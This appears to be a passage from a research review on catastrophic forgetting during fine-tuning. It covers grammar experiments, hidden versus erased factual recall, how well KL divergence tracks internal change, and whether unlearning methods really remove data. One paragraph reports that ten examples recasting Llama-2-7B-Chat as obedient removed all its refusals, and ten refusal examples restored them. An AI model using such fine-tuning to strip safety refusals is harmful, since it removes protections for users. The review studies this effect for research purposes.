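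The hypothesis makes a prediction about the learning rate, η. Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, rescales each update so that its size is roughly η, however large or small the gradient is. If successive updates to a weight point the same way, it moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and it moves about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore about

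D/η for a steady push, and (D/η)² for accumulated noise.

If the learning rate η is tripled, the model should suppress deleted rules three times sooner and lose their representations nine times sooner. The researchers tested three learning rates, each about three times the one below. The generation curves coincided when they multiplied the number of steps t by η, and the representation curves did when they multiplied it by η². Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t, as expected if noise accumulates.

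The gap between suppression and internal loss therefore shrinks as the learning rate rises. If suppression took 1,000 steps and internal loss took a million, tripling the learning rate would reduce these to about 333 and 111,000 steps. Internal loss would then take about 333 times as long as suppression, instead of 1,000 times as long.

Pushing the deleted rules to ever lower probabilities did not cause their representations to decline. The researchers tested this by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token already 8 nats below the most likely one (about 3,000 times less likely). Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but their representations still declined along the same curve as before.

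The researchers also controlled the drift directly. At each step, they moved every weight a small fraction ηλ of the way back towards its pretrained value, where λ sets the strength of the pull. The model almost stopped writing deleted rules, on the same schedule with or without the pull. Without it, the classifier's accuracy fell and the model lost the ability to interpret those rules. A strong enough pull preserved that ability and kept the classifier's accuracy close to 100 percent for the whole run.

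Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, had the opposite effect. It moves the weights away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ here is the strength of the decay. When this was shorter than the time noise needed, the representations deteriorated sooner. The early suppression again stayed the same.

In this grammar, the evidence for noise is strong, but the explanation for the early suppression is less complete. Luo and colleagues derived the timing of the suppression by assuming that the model's features stay fixed and only the final readout changes. They then trained a linearised version of the transformer, which can't develop new features. This version suppressed bottom-level rules on the same schedule as the full model but took longer at the higher levels. Some internal adaptation must therefore happen early in the full model, even though the synonyms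 keep nearly the same representation.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also found early internal change in a larger model, OLMo-1 1B, which has about a billion weights. Its features moved quickly in the first steps of SFT, and they moved much further at higher learning rates, although the training loss was similar across learning rates. This doesn't contradict the grammar result, because features can move without losing information.

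### When the other skills do the damage

Internal loss can also have a steadier cause than noise. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found one in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, so the features have to share space. After the network had learned to reconstruct all 16, they trained it to stop outputting one of them, feature B.

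The researchers measured how well the network's output for B separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. When they trained only the output side, the score fell to 0.505, but restoring just that output's bias, a single number, raised it to 0.815. The compressed representation still contained B, partly because they had frozen the part of the network that creates it.

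When they let that part train at the same rate, restoring the bias no longer helped. To find out why, they took the networks that had stopped outputting B and trained them only on the other 15 outputs. The strength of B's contribution to the compressed representation fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with B set to zero in every input, the strength stayed at 0.2.

B was independent of the other features, so any effect it had on their reconstruction was an error. Training removed that error by consistently weakening B, rather than changing it at random. If this also happens in language models, an old feature that the new task doesn't need could be lost much sooner than the noise account predicts whenever the new training text activates it. English-only training might spare French features for a while because English text rarely activates them.

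Even the weakened feature partly survived, since a more flexible classifier still scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the damage. Adding a little noise to the compressed representation lowered the classifier's score to 0.506, so little usable information remained. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave the same way.

The grammar study has a related limit, because deleting rules narrows what the model does, while much real fine-tuning teaches it something new. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, the activations changed during the initial adjustment and then slowly adapted to the new grammar. Their test didn't establish whether the old representations were gone. The study therefore shows a long delay between suppression and internal loss only for narrowing, and the delay may not occur when a new task conflicts with an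 old one.

### French before and after 100 steps

The English and French model provides a test on natural text. It has about 34 million weights and learned from documents in which each sentence appeared in a randomly chosen language. During English-only fine-tuning, its French output disappeared well before step 100, but the signs of internal loss appeared only after step 100.

One of those signs came from a test of whether the model could still use French after it had stopped writing it. Luo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted an English sentence after a French passage on the same subject, and then after unrelated French sentences. Early in fine-tuning, the relevant French passage helped about as much as a relevant English one. After the representations began to deteriorate, it barely helped.

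They also resumed training on the mixed text to see how quickly French returned. The checkpoint at 100 steps recovered almost immediately to the level of the original bilingual model. Checkpoints at 1,000 steps or later relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English learned it. These later checkpoints and the English-only model still learned French faster than a network starting from random weights, because English and French share some structure.

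This comparison makes it unlikely that the late loss is an artifact of the activation measure. It also shows that old representations can survive only briefly. In the grammar, representations outlasted behaviour by orders of magnitude. Here, most of the advantage from having learned French disappeared between 100 and 1,000 steps, and 1,000 steps is only 1 percent of the original training.

Weight decay is unlikely to explain the loss, because it would take about 167,000 steps to take effect at this experiment's settings, and the pattern was similar without it. The role of noise in the bilingual model is less certain, because the researchers tested the effect of the learning rate only in the grammar. They fine-tuned one model for each condition. They found similar results with French-only training and with a second language pair, English and Turkish.

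Relearning results were less clear in the grammar itself. The longer the model had trained without the deleted rules, the more slowly it relearned them, and the slowdown began while the classifier could still read their representations almost perfectly. Deeper suppression takes longer to undo even when no internal representations have been lost. Still, after the rules were suppressed but before their representations were lost, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. That advantage later disappeared at every level except the top.

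The evidence from larger models is thin. The researchers fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, on Python files that all followed one convention for indentation or for inserting values into text. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". Their conclusion that the separation is a general phenomenon of fine-tuning on natural language goes further than these results support.

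### What KL would show along the way

Luo and colleagues didn't test whether KL predicts internal forgetting, so we have to infer its likely behaviour from their results. For example, at a single choice in the grammar, the base model gives equal probability to six continuations, and fine-tuning suppresses three while keeping the other three equally likely.

| Total probability of the three deleted continuations | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
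|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 0.69 |

Both directions of KL rise while the model is only suppressing the deleted rules and can still interpret them. Reverse KL then levels off at about 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, and would stay there even as the representations deteriorated. Forward KL keeps rising as the deleted continuations become rarer, even if the representations are not deteriorating. Under the loss that stopped pushing at 8 nats, forward KL would probably have levelled off too, but the representations still declined.

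We therefore can't reliably infer internal loss from a large KL early in training, or rule it out from a stable KL later. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) similarly found that an early collapse in the performance of speech-recognition models did not determine whether lasting damage followed. If an early collapse reflects suppression, that would also fit cases in which recall disappears and later returns.

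The learning-rate results suggest that two runs with the same KL can differ internally. Suppose one run uses three times the learning rate of another for a third as many steps. The consistent part of the updates moves the weights equally far in both runs, so their outputs should change by similar amounts. But accumulated noise moves the weights √3 (about 1.7) times as far in the run with the higher learning rate. That run should lose more of its old representations, and KL on the new task would barely reflect the loss.

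The choice of prompts would also matter. New-task prompts in the grammar contain only kept rules, and the model's predictions on those improved throughout. Prompts with deleted rules in the context would eventually reveal the loss, but KL on them would already be large from suppression, because the base model still predicts deleted continuations and the tuned model doesn't. Comparing only the two models' relative probabilities among kept continuations, which corresponds to the within-skill term in the split of forward KL, would remove most of this effect.

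The two-timescale study leaves RL to future work, so it is harder to say what these results mean for RL. Random differences between batches affect RL updates too, so the noise account gives no reason to expect less internal loss from RL. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL changed the representations of ordinary text much less than SFT did. A lower learning rate could explain this, since the time to internal loss depends on the square of the learning rate, but a real difference between the methods could too. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to use the same learning rate and number of steps for both methods.

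## When is lost recall hidden, and when is it erased?

The grammar model stopped using rules that were absent from its new data. Lost factual recall can be more puzzling, because a model trained on facts about new people may start giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly about other people, even though nothing in the new data contradicts the old facts. The old answers may still be stored, or training may have overwritten them. Some lost answers come back in ways that new learning can't explain, so researchers can tell that those answers were still stored.

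### Early evidence of recovery

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, according to Palit and colleagues. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, reports a three-point loss in common-sense accuracy in all 12 fine-tuned runs and traces it to the test's use of long generated answers. A loss can therefore appear in every run even when no ability has disappeared.

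Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

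To test whether the old facts had survived, the researchers retrained checkpoints from this training for one pass on half of the old questions, then tested them on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. The checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100 percent, and even the last one reached 96 percent.

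A second experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused every harmful request in the test. Ten training examples that recast it as an obedient agent reduced its refusal rate to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99 percent. This is weaker evidence that the original behavior survived, because a model might learn a general habit of refusing from ten examples, whereas it could not learn thousands of unrelated facts about other people that way.

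Zheng and colleagues conclude that the new training undid the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a task. Freezing the lower layers raised final accuracy on old questions from 11 to 44 percent, but mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 percent. They don't establish what hides the facts or whether the model could recall them again without any old data.

Related effects were already known in much smaller networks. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) describes experiments from the 1980s in which retraining a network on part of an old training set also improved its performance on the rest. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) found that this recovery depended on the original learning and was larger when retraining moved the weights further back towards their old values.

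Harvey and Stone went further and used no old examples. Their network learned 100 pairs of patterns, then lost some of that skill while training on five new pairs. When it trained on another five unrelated pairs, performance on the original 100 improved after the first pass in 63 percent of 380 runs. Their geometric explanation is that, in a space with many dimensions, a step towards an unrelated target removes a little of the earlier displacement and adds a nearly perpendicular one, so the weights at first move closer to their old position. After the fifth pass, fewer than half of the runs still showed the improvement.

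### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues found a much larger recovery in a transformer that kept training on the same new facts. They invented two populations of 2,000 people, A and B, with six attributes each, such as birthplace and employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, using one for A and the other for B. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on both populations until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

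When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely fell at first, but recall of A went through three phases. In a transformer with MLP blocks, it collapsed to 53 percent by step 30, recovered to 93 percent, and then eroded to about 75 percent. The model never saw A's facts during fine-tuning, so the facts it recalled again must have remained stored during the collapse.

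Recall of A fell further, to 12 percent, in a version of the transformer without MLP blocks. Yet for 86 percent of A's facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The errors arose mostly because the model now ranked answers from the other half higher, not because it confused A's facts with one another.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that a model's recall of old people collapsed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new ones, before it had learned much about the new people. Attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, so they concluded that training had corrupted associations stored in the feed-forward layers. The later results show that such a collapse can happen without corruption, but not that this is what happened in the earlier experiment,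 where old and new people seem to have shared the same pools of answers.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a minimal memory. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

All facts share the vector μ, just as they might share the wording "The hometown of … is", and eᵢ is a random vector specific to each fact. The number α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by W₂ to get a score, or logit, for each answer.

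During fine-tuning, each new fact b produces an error δ_b, the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Gradient descent changes W₁ by minus the average of δ_b times the transposed key k_b. Applying that change to the key of an old fact a shows how its hidden state moves:

rate of change of hₐ = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b, summed over the n new facts.

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap k_b · kₐ is close to α for every pair of facts. The formula therefore reduces to about −α times the average error. This doesn't depend on which old fact we choose, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction.

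The movement is large only if the errors on the new facts shift probability in the same direction. Before fine-tuning, the model's guesses about unfamiliar people are spread over both halves of the answers. If all the new answers lie in one half, every error shifts probability towards that half. If they come from both halves, the shifts mostly cancel, and only the slow decline remains.

Learning the individual facts takes longer. A new fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight 1/n, whereas the common part of the errors enters with weight α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the common part had 64 times the weight.

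A small calculation shows how this can hide a fact. Suppose two old answers have logits of 5 and 3, and two answers in the new region have logits of 2 and 1. The top old answer has a probability of 0.83. Adding 4 to both logits in the new region lowers that probability to 0.21 and makes a new answer the most likely, at 0.56. Forward KL is about 1.17 nats.

The two old answers still have logits of 5 and 3, so their order and the ratio of their probabilities are unchanged. All of the KL comes from moving probability between the regions, as it came from the choice of language when the French was intact. Subtracting 4 from the new region's logits restores every probability exactly.

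### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Every standard transformer rescales h to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. A larger common shift therefore leaves less of that length for the part of the state that identifies the particular fact. If that part has length 1 and a perpendicular shift grows from 0 to 2, the part shrinks from the full length of the rescaled state to 1/√5 of it, or about 45 percent.

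At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts point confidently to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the individual parts point to those, and shrinking them does harm. Training then reduces the shift, and it does so for old and new facts together. With some simplifications, the length s of the shift obeys

rate of change of s = α √d σ ( σ γ_shared − s γ_own ) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

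Here d is the number of dimensions and σ the length of the individual part. The margin γ_shared measures how much the common direction favours the right new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for the individual parts. The first term soon becomes small, because the common direction can pick the right region but not the right answer within it. The second term increases the shift early on, when γ_own is negative, and reduces it once γ_own turns positive.

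Without normalisation, the formula becomes α γ_shared, and nothing reverses the shift. In simulations without it, recall of the old facts collapsed and never returned. Even with normalisation, recall doesn't return completely, because the pull weakens as the errors on the new facts vanish, and because W₂ keeps part of its bias towards the new answers.

This account predicts that recovery depends on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the transformer without MLP blocks, the step at which recall was lowest ranged from 34 to 100, but the model recalled between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts at each of these points. Higher learning rates also made recall fall further, which this account doesn't explain.

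### Removing the shift from trained models

The researchers tested the mechanism directly by splitting the change in each old fact's logits into the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute and the remainder for that fact. When recall was at its lowest, subtracting the average raised it from 53 to 99 percent in the transformer with MLP blocks. The correction was the same for all 2,000 people in A, so it couldn't have supplied any particular person's answer, which must still have been in the tuned model.

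A pretrained language model is harder to correct in this way, because its old facts come up in many different contexts. Palit and colleagues therefore edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 percent of the 422 facts they tracked. They chose new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old answers.

For every weight matrix in the transformer blocks, the researchers took the difference between the tuned and base versions and found its top singular direction, the rank-one piece that accounts for the most change. If the new facts all produce the same shift, this piece should contain much of it. They subtracted the corresponding piece from each of the 112 matrices, tested the model, and restored the weights before training continued. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size.

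They fine-tuned on new facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In separate runs, they fine-tuned on new facts about real products and their manufacturers.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Top direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled | Top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
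| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then partly recovered before eroding again. With real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact, but the edit restored 24 of the 32 points lost by step 400, so most of that loss was not erasure.

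Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model can infer about an answer from its subject. An invented name gives no clue to a person's employer, so the model has to learn each fact individually, whereas a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker. For products, the common direction therefore keeps helping with the new facts, and nothing in training pushes the model to undo the shift. This explanation fits the theory, but the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the comparison comes from a single pretrained model.

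The random control shows that not every disturbance of the weights brings the old facts back. It is weaker evidence against another explanation, that the edit works by moving the model back towards its base version. The top direction held about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical update. Removing it brings a matrix about 8 percent closer to its base value, while subtracting a random matrix of the same size as the removed part takes it about 7 percent further away. Shrinking the whole update by 8 percent would be a useful additional control.

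To test whether the edit only rewinds training, the researchers compared the edited model with earlier checkpoints that recalled the same share of new facts. For real products, when both recalled 34 percent of new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of old facts and the ordinary training run recalled 73 percent. When both recalled 66 percent of new facts, the gap narrowed to 79 percent against 72 percent. The edit therefore does more than rewind training, but late in training, stopping earlier could also provide much of its benefit for old facts.

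### Damage to individual facts

Subtracting the common shift does not remove the erosion. The overlap between an old key and a new one is only approximately α, and the small remainder differs from pair to pair. Because of these remainders, each new fact also pushes each old fact in its own direction. Nothing in the minimal model pulls an old fact back, so the displacements accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors.

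This drift has a preferred direction, unlike the noise that Luo and colleagues proposed for their grammar. When the minimal model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer from a random new fact.

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent this damage. In one simulation, the researchers removed the shared part of every update during training. Recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent after ordinary training. Rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

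A large loss of recall is therefore most likely to be reversible when the old questions have much in common and the new answers lie in a region that the old facts don't use. Recall can return without help only if the model also has to learn each new fact separately. B's facts did not meet the condition about answers, because the new people's answers came from the same half. Recall of B's facts avoided the collapse but eroded steadily in the minimal model, and subtracting the common shift barely improved it.

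The similarity between old and new facts also matters in larger models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they could already recall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts, so fine-tuning on the question format alone did not cause the drop.

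Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on synthetic facts whose subjects had either realistic names or random identifiers. With realistic names, forgetting increased as the number of facts grew, but even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations.

In the first experiment, the decline levelled off once the model had learned the unknown facts, as expected if errors on those facts were driving the drift. But a random identifier may share less of the common component as well as fewer individual features, so we can't tell from the comparison of names how much of the lost recall was hidden and how much was erased. Removing the top direction of the updates in these models would help separate the two.

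### What KL would register in each phase

We have to infer how KL would change through the three phases. On prompts about A's facts, forward KL should rise sharply during the collapse and fall during the recovery. In the earlier example, forward KL was 1.17 nats when the shift added 4 to the new region's logits. If that shift shrinks by three quarters, KL drops to about 0.04 nats and the probability of the top old answer returns to 0.76.

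Erosion can produce the same KL for a single fact. Suppose training lowers only the right answer's logit, from 5 to about 1.65, instead of raising the new region's logits. Forward KL is again 1.17 nats, but the right answer now ranks third, behind the other old answer and one of the new ones. Correcting a common shift would not restore its rank.

Averaging KL over many facts could be even more misleading. If a tenth of the old facts are damaged this way and the rest are unchanged, the average KL is 0.12 nats. It would be ten times as high at the bottom of the collapse, when every fact has shifted but none is lost. Judged by old-task KL, the model would appear to be in better condition during the erosion, even though that is the only phase with lasting losses.

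KL on the new facts' prompts should behave differently, because it also reflects what the model learns. Suppose the base model spreads its guesses about an unfamiliar person evenly over 200 answers. When fine-tuning has moved 99 percent of the probability to the half that contains the new answers, forward KL is 1.61 nats. It rises to 4.55 nats when the model has learned the fact and assigns 99 percent to the right answer, with the rest spread evenly over the others. KL on these prompts would thus keep rising while recall of the old facts fell, recovered and fell again, so the same level of recall would occur at several values of KL.

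Limiting KL can still protect recall. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the KL between the model in training and a frozen copy that had learned only the question format. The drop in recall of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalising changes to the weights worked less well. This supports KL as a guide to behavioural forgetting, but a penalty that only prevented a temporary collapse in recall would look equally successful in the short run, even if the model kept gradually losing individual facts internally.

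We don't know how often these phases occur in ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments measured recall of short factual answers in small models, often scoring only the first token. Palit and colleagues call their minimal model "deliberately extreme" and expect recovery driven by normalisation to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general.

Lost reasoning ability may also be hidden rather than erased. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models trained on repeated solutions seemed to lose mathematical ability, but it returned after training on answer format alone. This suggests that the ability had survived, but it doesn't identify what had hidden it. If the cause was a common shift, removing the top direction of the weight updates should restore the ability without more training.

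## Can two models give nearly the same outputs and differ inside?

KL overestimates the damage inside a model when recall collapses and later returns. It could also underestimate the damage if fine-tuning barely changed the outputs but altered the computation behind them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and still have final representations that no linear map can match to each other. The theorem does not show that fine-tuning ever produces such a pair.

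### What identical outputs guarantee

The proof concerns the last step of a language model. The network turns a text x into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, its final representation, and it stores a vector g(y) of the same size for every possible next token y. A token's score is the product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) ), summed over every token y′.

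Many image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of tokens, so "answer" will cover both here. For any reference answer y₀, taking logarithms and subtracting removes the sum:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·( g(y) − g(y₀) ).

The left side depends only on the model's outputs, so if a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives exactly the same outputs, the right sides must match too. If M answers have linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), they give M equations for the M coordinates of f(x). Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

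This argument requires a diversity condition. The final representations must span all M dimensions after we subtract a reference vector, and so must the answer vectors. This condition also makes A invertible. The answer vectors can easily satisfy it because a language model has far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens).

Exact agreement between two models' outputs is therefore strong evidence about their last layers. If a linear classifier can extract a fact from one model's final representation, another linear classifier can extract it from the other model's. But this requires the models to assign the same probability to every token on every input, including tokens with negligible probability.

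### Four answers on a circle

Near agreement gives no such guarantee, as a small version of the construction with two dimensions and four answers shows. The first model places the answer vectors A, B, C and D in that order around a circle, a quarter turn apart. The second model swaps the last two, so the order is A, B, D, C. All the answer vectors have length ρ. There are four inputs, one for each answer, and each model represents an input by a vector of length 1 in the direction of that model's vector for the matching answer.

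Both models give the right answer the same probability and differ only on the wrong ones. On the input for A, the first model gives D a score of 0, because D lies at a right angle, and C a score of −ρ, because C lies opposite. The second model reverses these two scores. The KL divergence is the same on all four inputs:

KL = ρ (1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

This KL divergence is 0.13 nats when ρ is 3, 0.015 when ρ is 6, and 0.00007 when ρ is 12. As the vectors get longer, the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for D grows in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities shrink exponentially. KL weights each log-ratio by the answer's probability, so a large log-ratio for a very unlikely answer adds almost nothing.

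The representations of the inputs stay fixed throughout, and no linear map turns the first model's representations into the second's. In the first model, the inputs for A and C lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and any linear map would keep it there. In the second model, A and C are neighbours, so their midpoint lies off centre.

Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result for any representation with at least two dimensions and more answers than dimensions. They also built pairs of two-dimensional models with permuted answers and measured how well a linear map could match one model's representations to the other's. They used the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when there is no linear relation.

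| Length of answer vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

When every input has a single correct label, longer answer vectors also push each model's loss towards zero. Two models can therefore both fit their data almost perfectly while arranging their internal representations of it in unrelated ways.

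The difference can still affect behaviour if something rules out the usual answer. Suppose ρ is 12 and a program forbids answer A on the input for A. The first model then splits its probability between B and D, and the second between B and C. The KL divergence between the models rises from 0.00007 to about 6 nats.

### A distance that counts unlikely answers

KL misses the rearrangement because it ignores unlikely answers, so Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that doesn't weight answers by their probability. Let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and let ψ′(y) be the same quantity for the second model. The core of the new distance is the largest value, over answers y, of

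the standard deviation over inputs x of [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ].

They make the same comparison for the reference answer, and again with inputs and answers swapped. The distance is the largest of these values. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, make it a true metric. Longer answer vectors increase the log-ratios and ψ by the same factor, so lengthening the vectors no longer hides the disagreement. On the constructed pairs, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001.

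A small enough value of this distance does guarantee similar representations. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the final representations, measured from 0 to 1 after a suitable linear change of coordinates, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but only 0.00012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The proof also requires the comparison to include every label except one. In a language model the labels are tokens, so a single token that the model would never write could determine the whole distance. For these reasons, the distance is not yet a practical replacement for KL.

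### Does training lead to such pairs?

Separately trained networks arrange the same classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the final representation to two dimensions. Automobiles and trucks formed neighbouring clusters in all ten networks, as did cats and dogs, but airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. These two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

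The KL between these two networks was about 1.13, which is not small, so they show only that two networks can perform equally well with different representations. Using two dimensions also limits how clusters can be arranged, since a cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks ended up with closer output distributions and more similar representations, so large models may have less freedom to differ internally.

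Fine-tuning differs from these cases because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. In the circle example, moving from the first arrangement to the second in small steps would require passing through a large KL. The order of the four vectors can change only if one answer stops being the most likely one on its own input. If the base model was nearly certain of that answer, forward KL on that input must then reach at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With three or more dimensions, the vectors can move around each other without this large KL, but there is no obvious reason to expect this from ordinary fine-tuning.

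A milder change is much easier to reach. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the answer vectors alone and shifts the final representation of one input by a small vector Δ. Then

forward KL ≈ ½ × the variance of Δ·g(y), with y drawn from the base model's output distribution.

The shift noticeably affects KL only if it changes the relative scores of answers that the base model might give. For example, when a shift changes the gap between two tokens' scores by 1, the formula gives 0.125 nats if the base model was evenly split between them, but only 0.005 nats if it was split 99 to 1. So where the model is nearly certain of the next token, its final representation can move a long way while KL stays small.

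A large internal change can happen without any forgetting. Both models on the circle answer every question correctly, so neither has lost a skill. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues note that a similar analysis of earlier layers would first need a theory of when outputs determine those layers, which is still an open problem.

### Removing a class of images

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as private records, without retraining the model from scratch. The goal is internal forgetting, so a model that only stops giving the old answers has failed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the unwanted data, which show what the network would look like if it had never seen those data.

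They first prove that matching the retrained model's outputs is not enough. Let h be the final representation of an input and W the matrix that turns it into scores. Suppose there is a nonzero vector z with Wz = 0. Adding z to the representation of every input in the unwanted data gives

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh.

The representations differ even though the outputs are identical, and a linear classifier could detect the shift. This doesn't contradict the exact result for identical outputs, because the diversity condition rules out any such z. An image classifier with 512 dimensions and ten labels violates the condition and has a subspace of at least 502 dimensions that doesn't affect its outputs. A language model with more tokens than dimensions usually has no such directions at its last layer, although some directions in earlier layers may have no effect on later ones. The theorem also doesn't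 show that the model retains anything, since z need not carry any information about the content of the images.

The main experiment used seven unlearning methods to remove the airplane class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues also retrained ten networks without airplanes as references, and an eleventh as a check. They used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly two networks group the same images. They also froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its final representation, using all ten original labels. The table leaves out two methods that greatly reduced accuracy on the other classes.

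| Network | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained networks, airplanes | Linear classifier accuracy, airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 | 83.4% |
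| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.63 | 70.2% |

All five unlearned networks look successful if we check only accuracy. But the internal representations of two retrained networks typically had a similarity between 0.78 and 0.84, and all five unlearned networks scored well below that when compared with a retrained network. SCRUB made the network's representation of airplanes less like a retrained network's than it was before unlearning.

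The best method depends on which internal measure is used. SCRUB is almost identical to retraining on the linear classifier, while the POUR methods do best on the similarity score, although one of them left airplanes the easiest to identify. Part of this difference may come from the similarity score, which can fall when an invertible linear map changes the representation without losing information. The classifier identified 45 percent of airplanes even in a network that had never trained on one, because features learned from other classes help to recognise them. Only accuracy well above 45 percent therefore suggests that something remains from the original training.

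These networks' outputs also differed from those of a retrained network, despite the matching accuracy. Yong and colleagues ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether images were in its training data. The test flagged 26.3 percent of the removed images for the retrained network, but between 4.2 and 40.2 percent for the five networks in the table. Yong and colleagues didn't measure KL, which might have revealed a difference too. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on accuracy, but weaker evidence about near-zero KL.

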